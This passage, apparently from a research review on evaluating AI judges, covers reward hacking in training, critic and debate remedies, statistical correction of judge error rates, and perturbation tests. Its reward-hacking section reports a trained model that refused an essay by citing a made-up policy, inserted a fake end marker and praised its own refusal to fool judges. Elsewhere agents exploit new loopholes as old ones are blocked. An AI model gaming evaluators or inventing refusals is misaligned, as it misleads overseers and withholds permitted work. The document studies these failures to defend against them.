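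The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold standard before the judge was used in training, on a scale where 100 is perfect. "Reward hacking" means the training judge's scores rose while the gold standard's eventually fell.

| Judge | Agreement | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
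| 8B, reasoning, trained only on final scores | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | High gold-standard scores |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | High gold-standard scores |

Non-reasoning judges of all sizes led to reward hacking, though larger ones delayed it. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters led to a milder form. Agreement before training predicted these outcomes poorly. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while the reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, whose agreement was almost four points lower, did not appear to.

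However, the high gold-standard scores did not reflect quality. When the researchers read more than 100 responses from a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found the same trick throughout. For example, when asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, the model refused, citing a made-up platform policy against writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker and praised its own refusal. The gold standard gave this response a 9. The researchers tried to block the trick by rewriting the judge's prompt, but this failed.

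The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 per cent of the time, which placed the small model above Gemini 2.5. OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so this doesn't show that judges from other companies would make the same mistake. Both are older models, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

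Liu and colleagues found that the high scores depended on training the judges on the gold standard's written reasoning, which they take as a sign that detailed supervision makes a judge more effective. Another explanation is that the judges learned the gold standard's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so tricks that fooled the judges also fooled the gold standard. The apparent success would then reflect an error shared by the training judge and the evaluator. Judges trained only on the gold standard's final scores may have had different weaknesses, and the gold standard could detect when those were exploited.

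### A critic with an outside check

One remedy is to train a second model to look for the agent's mistakes. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *RLAC*, a critic reads each output and names one requirement that it probably fails, such as a particular fact in a biography. An external validator then checks that objection. If the validator confirms it, the critic earns 1 and the agent 0, and otherwise the rewards are reversed. The agent $\pi$ and the critic $\kappa$ therefore pull in opposite directions:

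$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,c)\big],$$

where $R$ is 1 if output $a$ for task $s$ meets the requirement $c$ that the critic chose, and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect critic would always find a broken requirement if there was one, so the agent could win only by meeting them all.

The method raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 65.3 to 88.9 per cent. Checking every fact gave 86.7 per cent but needed almost six times as many validator calls. Training with a fixed reward model gave only 72.3 per cent.

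To find out which parts mattered, the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones in a smaller model's training. The share of correct facts fell to 60.7 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9. Freezing the critic gave 82.5 per cent, compared with 81.7 for the full method, but the agent achieved this by writing less, with about 18 correct facts per biography instead of 22.

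Freezing the critic did more obvious harm in a programming task, where the share of its proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent. Some decline would be natural as the agent's code improved, but a critic that kept learning stayed above 39 per cent even though its agent ended up writing better code.

RLAC can remove a misreading shared by agent and critic if the validator doesn't share it. Suppose both models treat a third touch of water as allowed. If the critic occasionally objects to one and a touch counter confirms the objection, the critic is rewarded and learns to object more often. But a critic that never objects would never get that reward, so it wouldn't learn to object. For a rule such as "keep a professional tone", the validator would have to be a person or another learned judge, and either could share the misreading.

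A critic can also help without a validator, by arguing its case to the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems, with a judge weaker than the model being trained. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth as training went on. Adding a critic greatly delayed this decline and raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for training on the true answers.

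The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this. A debate might correct a careless misreading, since the critic can point out that "less than three" excludes three. But the critic gets no reward for a correct objection that the judge rejects, so debate offers little protection if the judge persists in the wrong reading.

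### Retraining or bypassing the judge

A developer can also update the judge whenever the agent finds a new exploit. In *Checking the Checkers*, retraining a judge on known exploits cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses seen with the original judge. But a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31 per cent of the time. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues blocked one loophole by rule in each of four runs, the agent exploited a different one every time.

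Whether retraining fixes a shared misreading depends on where the new labels come from. If they come from the model that taught the judge the mistake, the judge will learn it again. People are more likely to notice the mistake, and it becomes easier to find as the agent exploits it more often. In the water example, a person who inspected five random runs before training would have a 41 per cent chance of seeing a third touch that the judge had passed. After ten updates, the chance would be more than 99 per cent.

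A ground-truth checker could instead replace the judge on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using one on every tenth step largely restored learning when a faulty checker had only stalled it. When the faulty checker had made the model's performance collapse, they needed the ground-truth checker on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty checker, because it could combine that behaviour with a correct answer. A touch counter would penalise a third touch directly, because the third touch is itself the violation.

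How often the counter must run depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose it replaces the judge on a share $c$ of runs and gives the shortcut a reward of 0. The shortcut then earns $1-c$ on average, so the counter must check more than half of the runs for the detour, which earns 0.5, to be the better choice. With a penalty of 4, the shortcut earns $(1-c)-4c=1-5c$, and checking just over a tenth of the runs is enough. But very large penalties can stop an agent from moving at all.

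### A separate judge for evaluation

Evaluating an agent with a different judge can reveal that it is exploiting the training judge, but doesn't stop it from doing so. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions against lists of written criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the training judge's verdicts. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

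With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not trend upwards. The stronger judge greatly reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

The two training judges also made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. If these weaknesses are common to language models, the panel probably has some of them too. The researchers count only unanimous rejections, so they would miss any case in which even one panel member repeated the training judge's mistake.

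*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar warning sign, the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge doesn't affect whether this gap widens during training. But if both judges allow a third touch of water, their scores rise together as the agent takes more shortcuts, and the gap doesn't widen.

A second judge that applies the same written criteria will also miss any problem they leave out. When the panel compared medical answers using the criteria, it preferred the model trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained one on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without the criteria it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but the panel rated them less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the weight in the criteria was for things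 an answer should include, so the model could raise its score by adding material even when the judge applied every criterion correctly.

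## How can a judge be checked with a limited number of human labels?

A second judge can expose some of the training judge's mistakes, but trusted labels are needed to find out how many mistakes the two share. For most rules those labels come from people, and human labelling is slow and expensive. A developer might have 10,000 recorded runs and enough money to label 200 of them. The usual approach is to estimate the judge's error rates from the labelled runs, then use those rates to correct its total across all 10,000.

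### Correcting the reported violation rate

The correction needs the judge's recall and its *specificity*, the share of permitted cases that it passes. The judge flags real violations at a rate equal to its recall, and permitted cases at a rate of one minus its specificity:

$$\text{flagged rate}=\text{true rate}\times\text{recall}+(1-\text{true rate})\times(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Solving for the true rate gives

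$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

Suppose a judge flags 12 per cent of an agent's runs, with a specificity of 0.95 and a recall of 0.80. The true violation rate is then $0.07/0.75\approx 9.3$ per cent. But the recall of 0.80 may have been measured on a benchmark or on a different agent. If the judge shares some misreadings with this agent, it might catch only 54 per cent of the agent's violations, as in the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.4. With the same 12 per cent of runs flagged, the true rate would then be $0.07/0.49\approx 14.3$ per cent.

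Both answers fit the judge's verdicts equally well, so the developer has to measure the error rates on runs from the agent under test. Training makes old measurements especially unreliable. In the earlier example of the shortcut through water, the judge raised no false alarms and flagged 1.1 per cent of runs after five updates. A developer who still assumed its initial recall of 0.5 would estimate the true rate at 2.2 per cent, when it was 35.2 per cent.

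*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's error rates can differ between the models it judges. Two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions with known solutions, and two judges marked their answers. On biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's J, the denominator of the correction formula, is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For the judge Mistral Large, it was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

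Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, because dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the assumed rates. When the rates were measured separately for each model, the corrected result no longer clearly favored Qwen, but its interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

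A correction shared between two models can also be wrong when the judge's error rates for them are similar. On mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, which are not clearly different. The shared correction still estimated Gemma 3's accuracy as almost six points lower than the other model's, although their actual accuracies were within half a point of each other.

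### Which runs should people label?

People can find the violations a judge missed only by labeling runs it passed. Many teams would review the flags instead, since those seem to need attention, but the only errors they would find there are false alarms. The table shows what people would find in 1,000 runs at each of the two values of recall.

| | Recall 0.80 | Recall 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 93 | 143 |
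| Flags | 120 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 62% | 64% |
| Passes | 880 | 880 |
| Violations among the passes | 19 (2.1%) | 66 (7.5%) |

As in the earlier example of correlated errors, human labels on the items the judge flagged would barely distinguish the two cases. But a random sample of 200 items it passed would contain about four violations in one case and 15 in the other.

When missed violations are rarer, the sample has to be larger. If 1 per cent of passes hide a violation, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ random passes is

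$$1-0.99^{n},$$

which reaches 95 per cent at about 300 labels. Conversely, a developer who labels 300 passes and finds nothing can be reasonably confident that fewer than 1 per cent hide a violation. That could still mean 88 missed violations in 8,800 passes. Finding a single violation also says little about the rate. Even three violations in 300 passes are compatible with anything from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent.

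To estimate the total, the developer can sample flags and passes separately and weight the results:

$$\text{true rate}=\text{share flagged}\times\text{precision}+\text{share passed}\times\text{violation rate among passes}.$$

With 200 labels and a judge whose recall is 0.80, labeling about 63 flags and 137 passes gives the most precise estimate. At a recall of 0.54, the best split is 40 flags and 160 passes. The developer won't know the recall in advance, but a small pilot sample is enough to choose a sensible split.

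### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, starts with the judge's verdicts on all the unlabelled runs and adds a correction from the labelled ones:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{flagged rate on unlabelled runs}+\text{average of (human label}-\text{verdict) on labelled runs}.$$

For example, a judge might flag 12 per cent of the unlabelled runs. If it flags 25 of the 200 labelled runs and people find violations in 20 of the 200, it overcounts by 2.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the violation rate is 9.5 per cent.

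If the judge is poor, this can be less precise than ignoring it. A refined version called PPI++ therefore starts from the human labels and gives the verdicts an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{estimate}=\bar y+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{unlabelled}}-\hat p_{\text{labelled}}),$$

where $\bar y$ is the violation rate that people found in the labelled runs and $\hat p$ is the judge's flagged rate. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives $10+0.6\times(12-12.5)=9.7$ per cent. The weight shrinks towards zero as the judge's verdicts become less informative, so a useless judge does little harm.

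The next table gives each method's approximate margin of error, in percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, for 10,000 runs and 200 labels.

| Method | Recall 0.80 | Recall 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.0 | ±4.8 |
| Correction formula | ±4.5 | ±7.9 |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 | ±4.1 |
| Labels divided between flags and passes | ±2.6 | ±4.0 |

The correction formula does worse here than using the human labels alone. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence about how often the agent breaks the rule. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. None was accurate enough for the formula to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

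One advantage of the correction formula over PPI is that a developer can add extra violations to the labelled set, to learn more about recall, without biasing the estimate. This holds as long as the added violations are as hard for the judge to catch as the agent's own, and planted ones may not be. Adding violations biases PPI because it assumes that the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs the developer wants to measure.

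Fiedler recommends PPI++ with separate labels for each model, but even this method was inaccurate in biology. With Mistral Large as the judge, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

### Limiting how bad the judge can be

With only 20 labelled violations, chance differences in a few cases can greatly change the estimated recall. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise with *constrained maximum likelihood*, which finds the violation rate and judge error rates that together best explain all the data.

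Let $\theta$ be the true violation rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the share of permitted cases that the judge flags. The labelled runs contain $a$ caught violations, $b$ missed ones, $c$ false alarms and $d$ correct passes. The unlabelled runs contain $u$ flags and $v$ passes. The method maximises

$$\begin{aligned}&a\log(\theta R)+b\log(\theta(1-R))+c\log((1-\theta)F)+d\log((1-\theta)(1-F))\\&\quad+u\log g+v\log(1-g),\end{aligned}$$

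where $g=\theta R+(1-\theta)F$ is the expected flagged rate. It also keeps $R$ and $F$ within ranges that the labelled runs make plausible. If the judge caught 16 of 20 labelled violations, for instance, $R$ has to stay between about 0.67 and 0.87. The ranges narrow automatically as the labels accumulate.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the constraints lowered the average squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the same improvement as adding 10 per cent more labels. A version that estimated error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence lowered the squared error by up to about 30 per cent, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

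The estimate has some bias whenever the true error rates lie outside the permitted ranges. Shen and colleagues show that when violations are rare, an error in the false-positive rate $F$ matters more than an equal error in recall $R$. At a violation rate of 9.3 per cent, it matters almost ten times as much. The ranges can also come from outside information, but this is riskier. For example, a range for recall based on another agent could exclude the true value of 0.54 and lower the estimated violation rate.

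### How many labels can a judge save?

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of combining its verdicts with human labels can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts there are. For rule violations, this limit applies when the judge's accuracy is no higher than the share of runs in which the agent complies.

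Their argument has two steps. The first concerns the correlation $r$ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. (This is different from the error correlation between agent and judge.) With unlimited verdicts and $n$ randomly chosen labels, the best unbiased estimate is as precise as one from

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

labels without a judge. The second step shows that $r^2$ is at most one half if the judge errs at least as often as the agent breaks the rule.

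A small example makes the second step plausible. An agent breaks the rule in 10 of 100 runs, and the judge gives 10 wrong verdicts. If all 10 are missed violations, the judge never flags anything and is useless. At best, the judge catches all 10 violations and raises 10 false alarms, so half of its flags are correct. Then $r^2$ is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If violations become rarer and wrong verdicts remain equally common, this best-case value approaches two labels.

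The limit becomes harder to avoid as agents improve. A judge that is 95 per cent accurate would be well above the threshold for an agent that complies 80 per cent of the time, but it would need to be more than 99 per cent accurate for an agent that complies 99 per cent of the time.

When the judge shares errors with the agent, its verdicts save fewer human labels. In the earlier example with 100 violations and 100 wrong verdicts in 1,000 runs, 100 random labels combined with the judge's verdicts would be as informative as about 164 labels alone if the judge's errors were independent of the agent's, but only 127 if their correlation were 0.4.

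Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those judges are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of models.

There are two main ways around the limit. First, checking may be much easier for the judge than complying is for the agent, as when the judge only has to count touches in a finished run. If the judge makes half as many errors as the agent, the maximum factor rises from two to four. Second, the developer can use the verdicts to choose which runs to label, whereas the proof assumes a random choice. In the example with independent errors, dividing 100 labels evenly between flags and passes would make them worth about 278. With a correlation of 0.4, even the best division makes them worth only 143,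 because so many violations are scattered among the runs the judge passes.

### Does an old calibration still hold?

Developers release new agents often and would like to reuse the labels they have already paid for. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to a difficult mathematics problem. The training solutions came from older, weaker models. All nine combinations of judge model and training method scored lower on solutions from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

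Outdated training caused part of this drop, since judges trained on the newer solutions did better on them than the old judges in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Some of the drop could also occur because stronger models make subtler mistakes. The new judges lost little on older solutions, where they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old ones.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a routine check before anyone reuses a calibration. Their method works with judge scores on a continuous scale:

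1. Use trusted labels for one system to learn a function $f$ that converts the judge's score $S$, and optionally other features $X$ such as the length of the response, into the expected trusted score $Y$.
2. For each new system, collect 50 to 200 trusted labels and calculate the average of $Y-f(S,X)$.
3. If this average clearly differs from zero, calibrate again or don't report an absolute score for that system.

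One test of this method used about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The calibration was fitted to responses from Llama 3.3 70B. It passed the audit for a second copy of the same model, a copy with a different prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a system designed to give unhelpful answers, which it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. With trusted labels for 5 per cent of the prompts, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99 per cent of the time, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

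The "trusted" labels in this experiment came from GPT-5, not from people. The experiment shows that a cheap OpenAI model can replace an expensive one, but the audit would miss any misreading the two share. A separate test on programming tasks used unit tests as the standard. In that test, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065 and failed the audit.

An intentionally unhelpful system is also easy to detect, but the audit could miss a subtler change by chance. Suppose a developer calibrates a judge on an agent for which it catches 80 per cent of violations, then applies it to another for which it catches 54 per cent. The judge flags 12 per cent of each agent's runs, so the calibrated estimate of the violation rate stays at 9.3 per cent, although the second agent's true rate is 14.3 per cent. An audit of 50 random runs would detect the change only about one time in five, and an audit of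 200 about two times in three. An audit that concentrated on runs the judge had passed would detect it more often.

Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with the correction formula on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers. Their method had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the formula, partly because the formula reduces each score to a yes or no. But the formula was more reliable when the calibration set and the test set had different mixes of outcomes. Its average bias stayed below 0.007, while their method's reached 0.14.

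### Using other models to choose what to label

Random samples, especially small ones, are sometimes unrepresentative. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to avoid the least representative samples when estimating how closely a judge's scores follow human ones. The judge and several other models score every item, which is cheap. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them across all items. People label only that subset.

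Compared with random selection, this lowered the estimation error by 18.7 per cent on average and reduced the labels needed by 32.5 per cent. On one medical collection, it saved about $1,040 in expert time.

Metric Match estimates agreement between scores, not a violation rate, so a developer couldn't use its result in the correction formula. It also assumes that a subset typical of how models agree with one another is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. If every model allows a third touch of water, they all agree on those runs, and nothing in the method ensures that the sample includes them.

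### Which single verdicts are unreliable?

An accurate total doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, which matters if a verdict can block a customer's refund or suspend an account. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates the risk that each majority verdict of a panel of judges is wrong, without using any correct labels. Its risk score, SCUR, rises when the panel as a whole is undecided, when a judge's confidence doesn't match what the other judges' answers predict, or when the verdicts change after the researchers reorder the answers or reword the instructions.

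The table shows how often the majority was wrong overall and in the half of cases that SCUR rated safest.

| Test | All cases | Safest half |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences (Chatbot Arena) | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| Invented facts (HaluEval) | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| Instruction following (LLMBar) | 37.1% | 23.8% |

Simpler measures of uncertainty provide most of this benefit. With the best of them, the error rate in the safest half of verdicts was only 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points higher. On the instruction-following test, which is the most relevant to written rules, almost a quarter of the "safest" verdicts were wrong, although that test had only 83 cases.

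The SCUR score would not rise if every judge firmly held the same misreading under every wording. SCUR is more useful for deciding which cases a person should review. The developer still needs a separate random sample to estimate the violation rate, because the reviewed cases are unusually difficult.

### When the human labels are wrong

These methods treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. Either way, most of the annotators could still share the same misreading.

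In the earlier set of 100 runs, the judge treated a third touch of water as allowed, which gave a violation rate of 1 per cent instead of 30. Annotators who misread the rule in the same way would agree with all of its verdicts. The judge's measured recall and specificity would then both be 1, and the correction would leave the estimate at 1 per cent.

Adding annotators helps only if most people read the rule correctly. If each annotator has a 40 per cent chance of misreading it, a majority of three will be wrong 35 per cent of the time, and larger groups will be wrong less often. If the chance is 60 per cent, the majority of three will be wrong 65 per cent of the time, and adding annotators will make errors more frequent.

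Annotators may also see the judge's verdict before they decide, for example on the labelling screen, and be swayed by it. Suppose the judge catches 54 of 100 violations and the annotators accept half of its 46 wrong passes. They will record 77 violations, and the judge's measured recall will be 70 per cent instead of 54. Hiding the verdicts and mixing flags with passes in random order prevents this and takes almost no extra work.

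Some labels that appear to come from humans were produced by a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of the 54 collections of code used to test a judge. A model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so the judge's measured agreement with the "ground truth" is mostly agreement between models. The paper acknowledges this weakness, and also that all its agents and judges come from a single model family.

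Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to poorly instructed crowdworkers as well as to language models. A developer can treat ordinary annotators as another imperfect judge and check them against a few labels from someone who knows what the rule means. The rule's author is usually the best choice. Before the annotators start, the author could label a handful of runs at the rule's limit, including one with exactly three touches. If the annotators disagree with the author about that run, the developer should clarify the instructions before paying for 200 labels.

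## What can be tested without trusted labels?

A developer can find some of a judge's faults before paying for labels by making a controlled change to a case and checking how that affects the verdict. The table lists the main tests.

| Test | What the tester changes | Right response | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Same verdict | Instability |
| Paraphrase or reordering | Wording, layout or the order of the rules | Same verdict | Sensitivity to something irrelevant |
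| Minimal pair | One detail that decides the case | Different verdict | Blindness to that detail |
| Planted violation | A permitted run, so that it breaks the rule | "Violated" | Blindness to that kind of violation |

A repeat test doesn't require knowing the right verdict. Minimal pairs and planted violations require someone who knows what the rule means, but only for a few constructed cases. Those cases can't show how often the agent breaks the rule, because they aren't a sample of what it does.

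### Six cases for the water rule

Suppose a judge reads "Touch water less than three times" as "at most three times". The next table shows its verdicts on six cases.

| Case | Rule given to the judge | Touches | Correct verdict | This judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Original | 3 | Violation | Pass |
| 3 | Original | 4 | Violation | Violation |
| 4 | Paraphrase: "Keep your water touches to less than three" | 3 | Violation | Pass |
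| 5 | Negated: "Do not touch water less than three times" | 3 | Pass | Violation |
| 6 | Original, "unless you are carrying a key" (the agent has one) | 3 | Pass | Pass |

Cases 2, 4 and 5 expose the misreading to anyone who knows the correct verdicts. Cases 1, 3 and 6 do not.

A tester who only compares verdicts learns less. The judge gives the same verdict in cases 2 and 4, so it passes the paraphrase test. Its verdict changes between cases 2 and 5, as a correct judge's would, but in the opposite direction. The exception in case 6 should change the verdict on three touches, but the judge's verdict stays the same. A tester can only notice this error if they know that a third touch normally breaks the rule. A tester who misread the rule the same way would compare three touches with four, see the verdict change, and conclude that the judge understood the limit.

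A paraphrase is more likely to expose an error if it avoids the confusing words. "Touch water at most twice" sets the same limit, and a judge that has trouble with "less than" would probably flag three touches as a violation. That verdict would contradict the one in case 2, so at least one must be wrong. The conflicts that Liao and colleagues found between verdicts on single rules and on whole rulesets expose errors in the same way.

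### Stable verdicts can be consistently wrong

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges that choose the better of two chatbot answers, and collected about 541,000 verdicts. For 16 of the judges, they measured both how well verdicts repeated and whether the order of the answers mattered. They showed each pair in both orders and calculated

$$\text{position bias}=\big|P(\text{first answer wins})-0.5\big|.$$

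Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, 0.992 out of 1, but also the largest position bias, 0.192, which means it chose one position in about 69 per cent of its comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias (0.002). The researchers used the setting that minimises randomness, so high reliability was expected and was not evidence that the judges chose for good reasons.

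Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum set of checks before anyone deploys a judge, and three of them need no labels. They recommend repeating each case at least three times, swapping the order of the answers, and not calling a judge reliable based on a test-retest score above 0.95 unless its position bias is below 0.10. A judge of violations usually sees one run at a time, so it has no answers to swap. An equivalent check would be to reorder the rules or move an exception, which was enough to reverse the DeepSeek judge's verdict in the earlier health information case.

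### Why stability does not imply sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give each judge two scores. If $J(x)$ is the verdict on case $x$ and $T$ is an edit to the case, the scores are

$$S=P\big[J(x)=J(Tx)\big]\ \text{for edits that should not matter},$$

$$R=P\big[J(x)\neq J(Tx)\big]\ \text{for edits that should change the verdict}.$$

They prove that a judge can have any combination of $S$ and $R$. A judge that passes everything has $S=1$ and $R=0$, and one that reverses its verdict after every edit has $S=0$ and $R=1$. A judge can reach the values in between by keeping its verdict with probability $s$ after a harmless edit and changing it with probability $r$ after a meaningful one. No edit is both harmless and meaningful, so $s$ and $r$ can be set independently. A judge with a perfect stability score can therefore miss any share of the meaningful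 edits.

The proof only shows what is possible, so the researchers also tested seven real judges on deciding whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. One model wrote the edits, such as deleting "may" or replacing "some" with "all", and a model from another family screened them. Three people then decided whether each edit made the claim too strong, because a model might miss the same overstatements as the judges. The researchers discarded two types of supposedly harmless edit, both of which added length, because the people disagreed too often about whether the meaning had changed.

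On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319, so the judges rarely reacted to harmless edits but missed about two-thirds of the meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest $R$, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 0.093.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to another field | Yes | 44.5% |
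| Remove a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Change the format | No | 2.9% |

Removing a condition is the edit most like dropping an "unless" clause from a rule, and the judges missed it more than 60 per cent of the time. They probably detected more of these edits than that figure suggests. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set each judge's threshold so that harmless edits changed at most a tenth of its verdicts, so a small shift in the score might not have crossed the threshold. But a judge of violations also has to turn what it detects into a yes-or-no verdict.

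### When the test set gives away the answer

A judge's agreement with a public benchmark does not replace these tests, because surface features alone can predict some of the benchmark's labels. Chen and colleagues tested this on five public sets of labels with a simple predictor that used only features such as length, punctuation and formatting, and could not assess the quality of an answer. Four of the sets consist of pairs of answers, and on those the predictor matched 55 to 67 per cent of the labels, where guessing would match 50. The most predictable labels were the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot comparisons. In another set, RewardBench, choosing the shorter answer matched the label 59.7 per cent of the time.

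Agreement with 67 per cent of the MT-Bench votes would therefore be no evidence that a judge can recognise quality. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested matched 79 to 85 per cent of such votes, excluding ties, so surface features don't explain all of their agreement.

Planted violations can have the same weakness. If a generator tends to make violating responses longer, a judge can score well by preferring short ones. In an extreme case, the researchers tested a set whose labels recorded only which side of a generated pair each answer came from, and the predictor matched 99.6 per cent of the labels. A developer can train a similar predictor on length and punctuation, and rebuild the test set if the predictor can separate the violations from the clean cases.

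### Planted violations and cases with nothing to find

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool from the research organisation RAND that generates many of these tests. To plant a violation in an agent's record, one language model plans a series of edits and another makes them while keeping the rest of the record consistent. A person then accepts, corrects or rejects the result. The reviewer had to correct 14 of 16 records from a test of harmful agent behaviour, mainly because of the editing model's own safety restrictions.

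Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 11 of the 16 altered records, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each flagged 14. On 16 records edited to comply with the criteria, Gemini raised four false alarms and the other three judges raised one each. Differences of three records could easily be due to chance, so the test is more useful for finding specific violations that a judge misses than for ranking judges.

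Dev and colleagues also conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrases do, but their results for graded essays only weakly support this. After layout changes, the judges gave the expected grade 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time, depending on the change. They gave it only 37.5 per cent of the time for unaltered copies of the essays, so layout was probably not the main reason they missed the expected grade.

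A test set also needs cases with nothing to find. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) showed judges two identical answers, for which the only right verdict is a tie. They call any other verdict "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. They also tested whether the judges could pick the better of two different answers, and required the 95 per cent lower bound on the success rate to be at least 0.75.

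Two Qwen models each called all 102 pairs of identical answers ties, under both neutral and strict instructions. But under strict instructions they picked the better of two different answers only 58.8 and 79.4 per cent of the time, and the lower bounds on those rates, 53.9 and 74.5 per cent, did not meet the requirement. The lower score came mostly from calling too many pairs ties when one answer was better. gpt-oss-120b passed the test on different answers under neutral instructions but preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 cases, too many to meet the standard for identical pairs.

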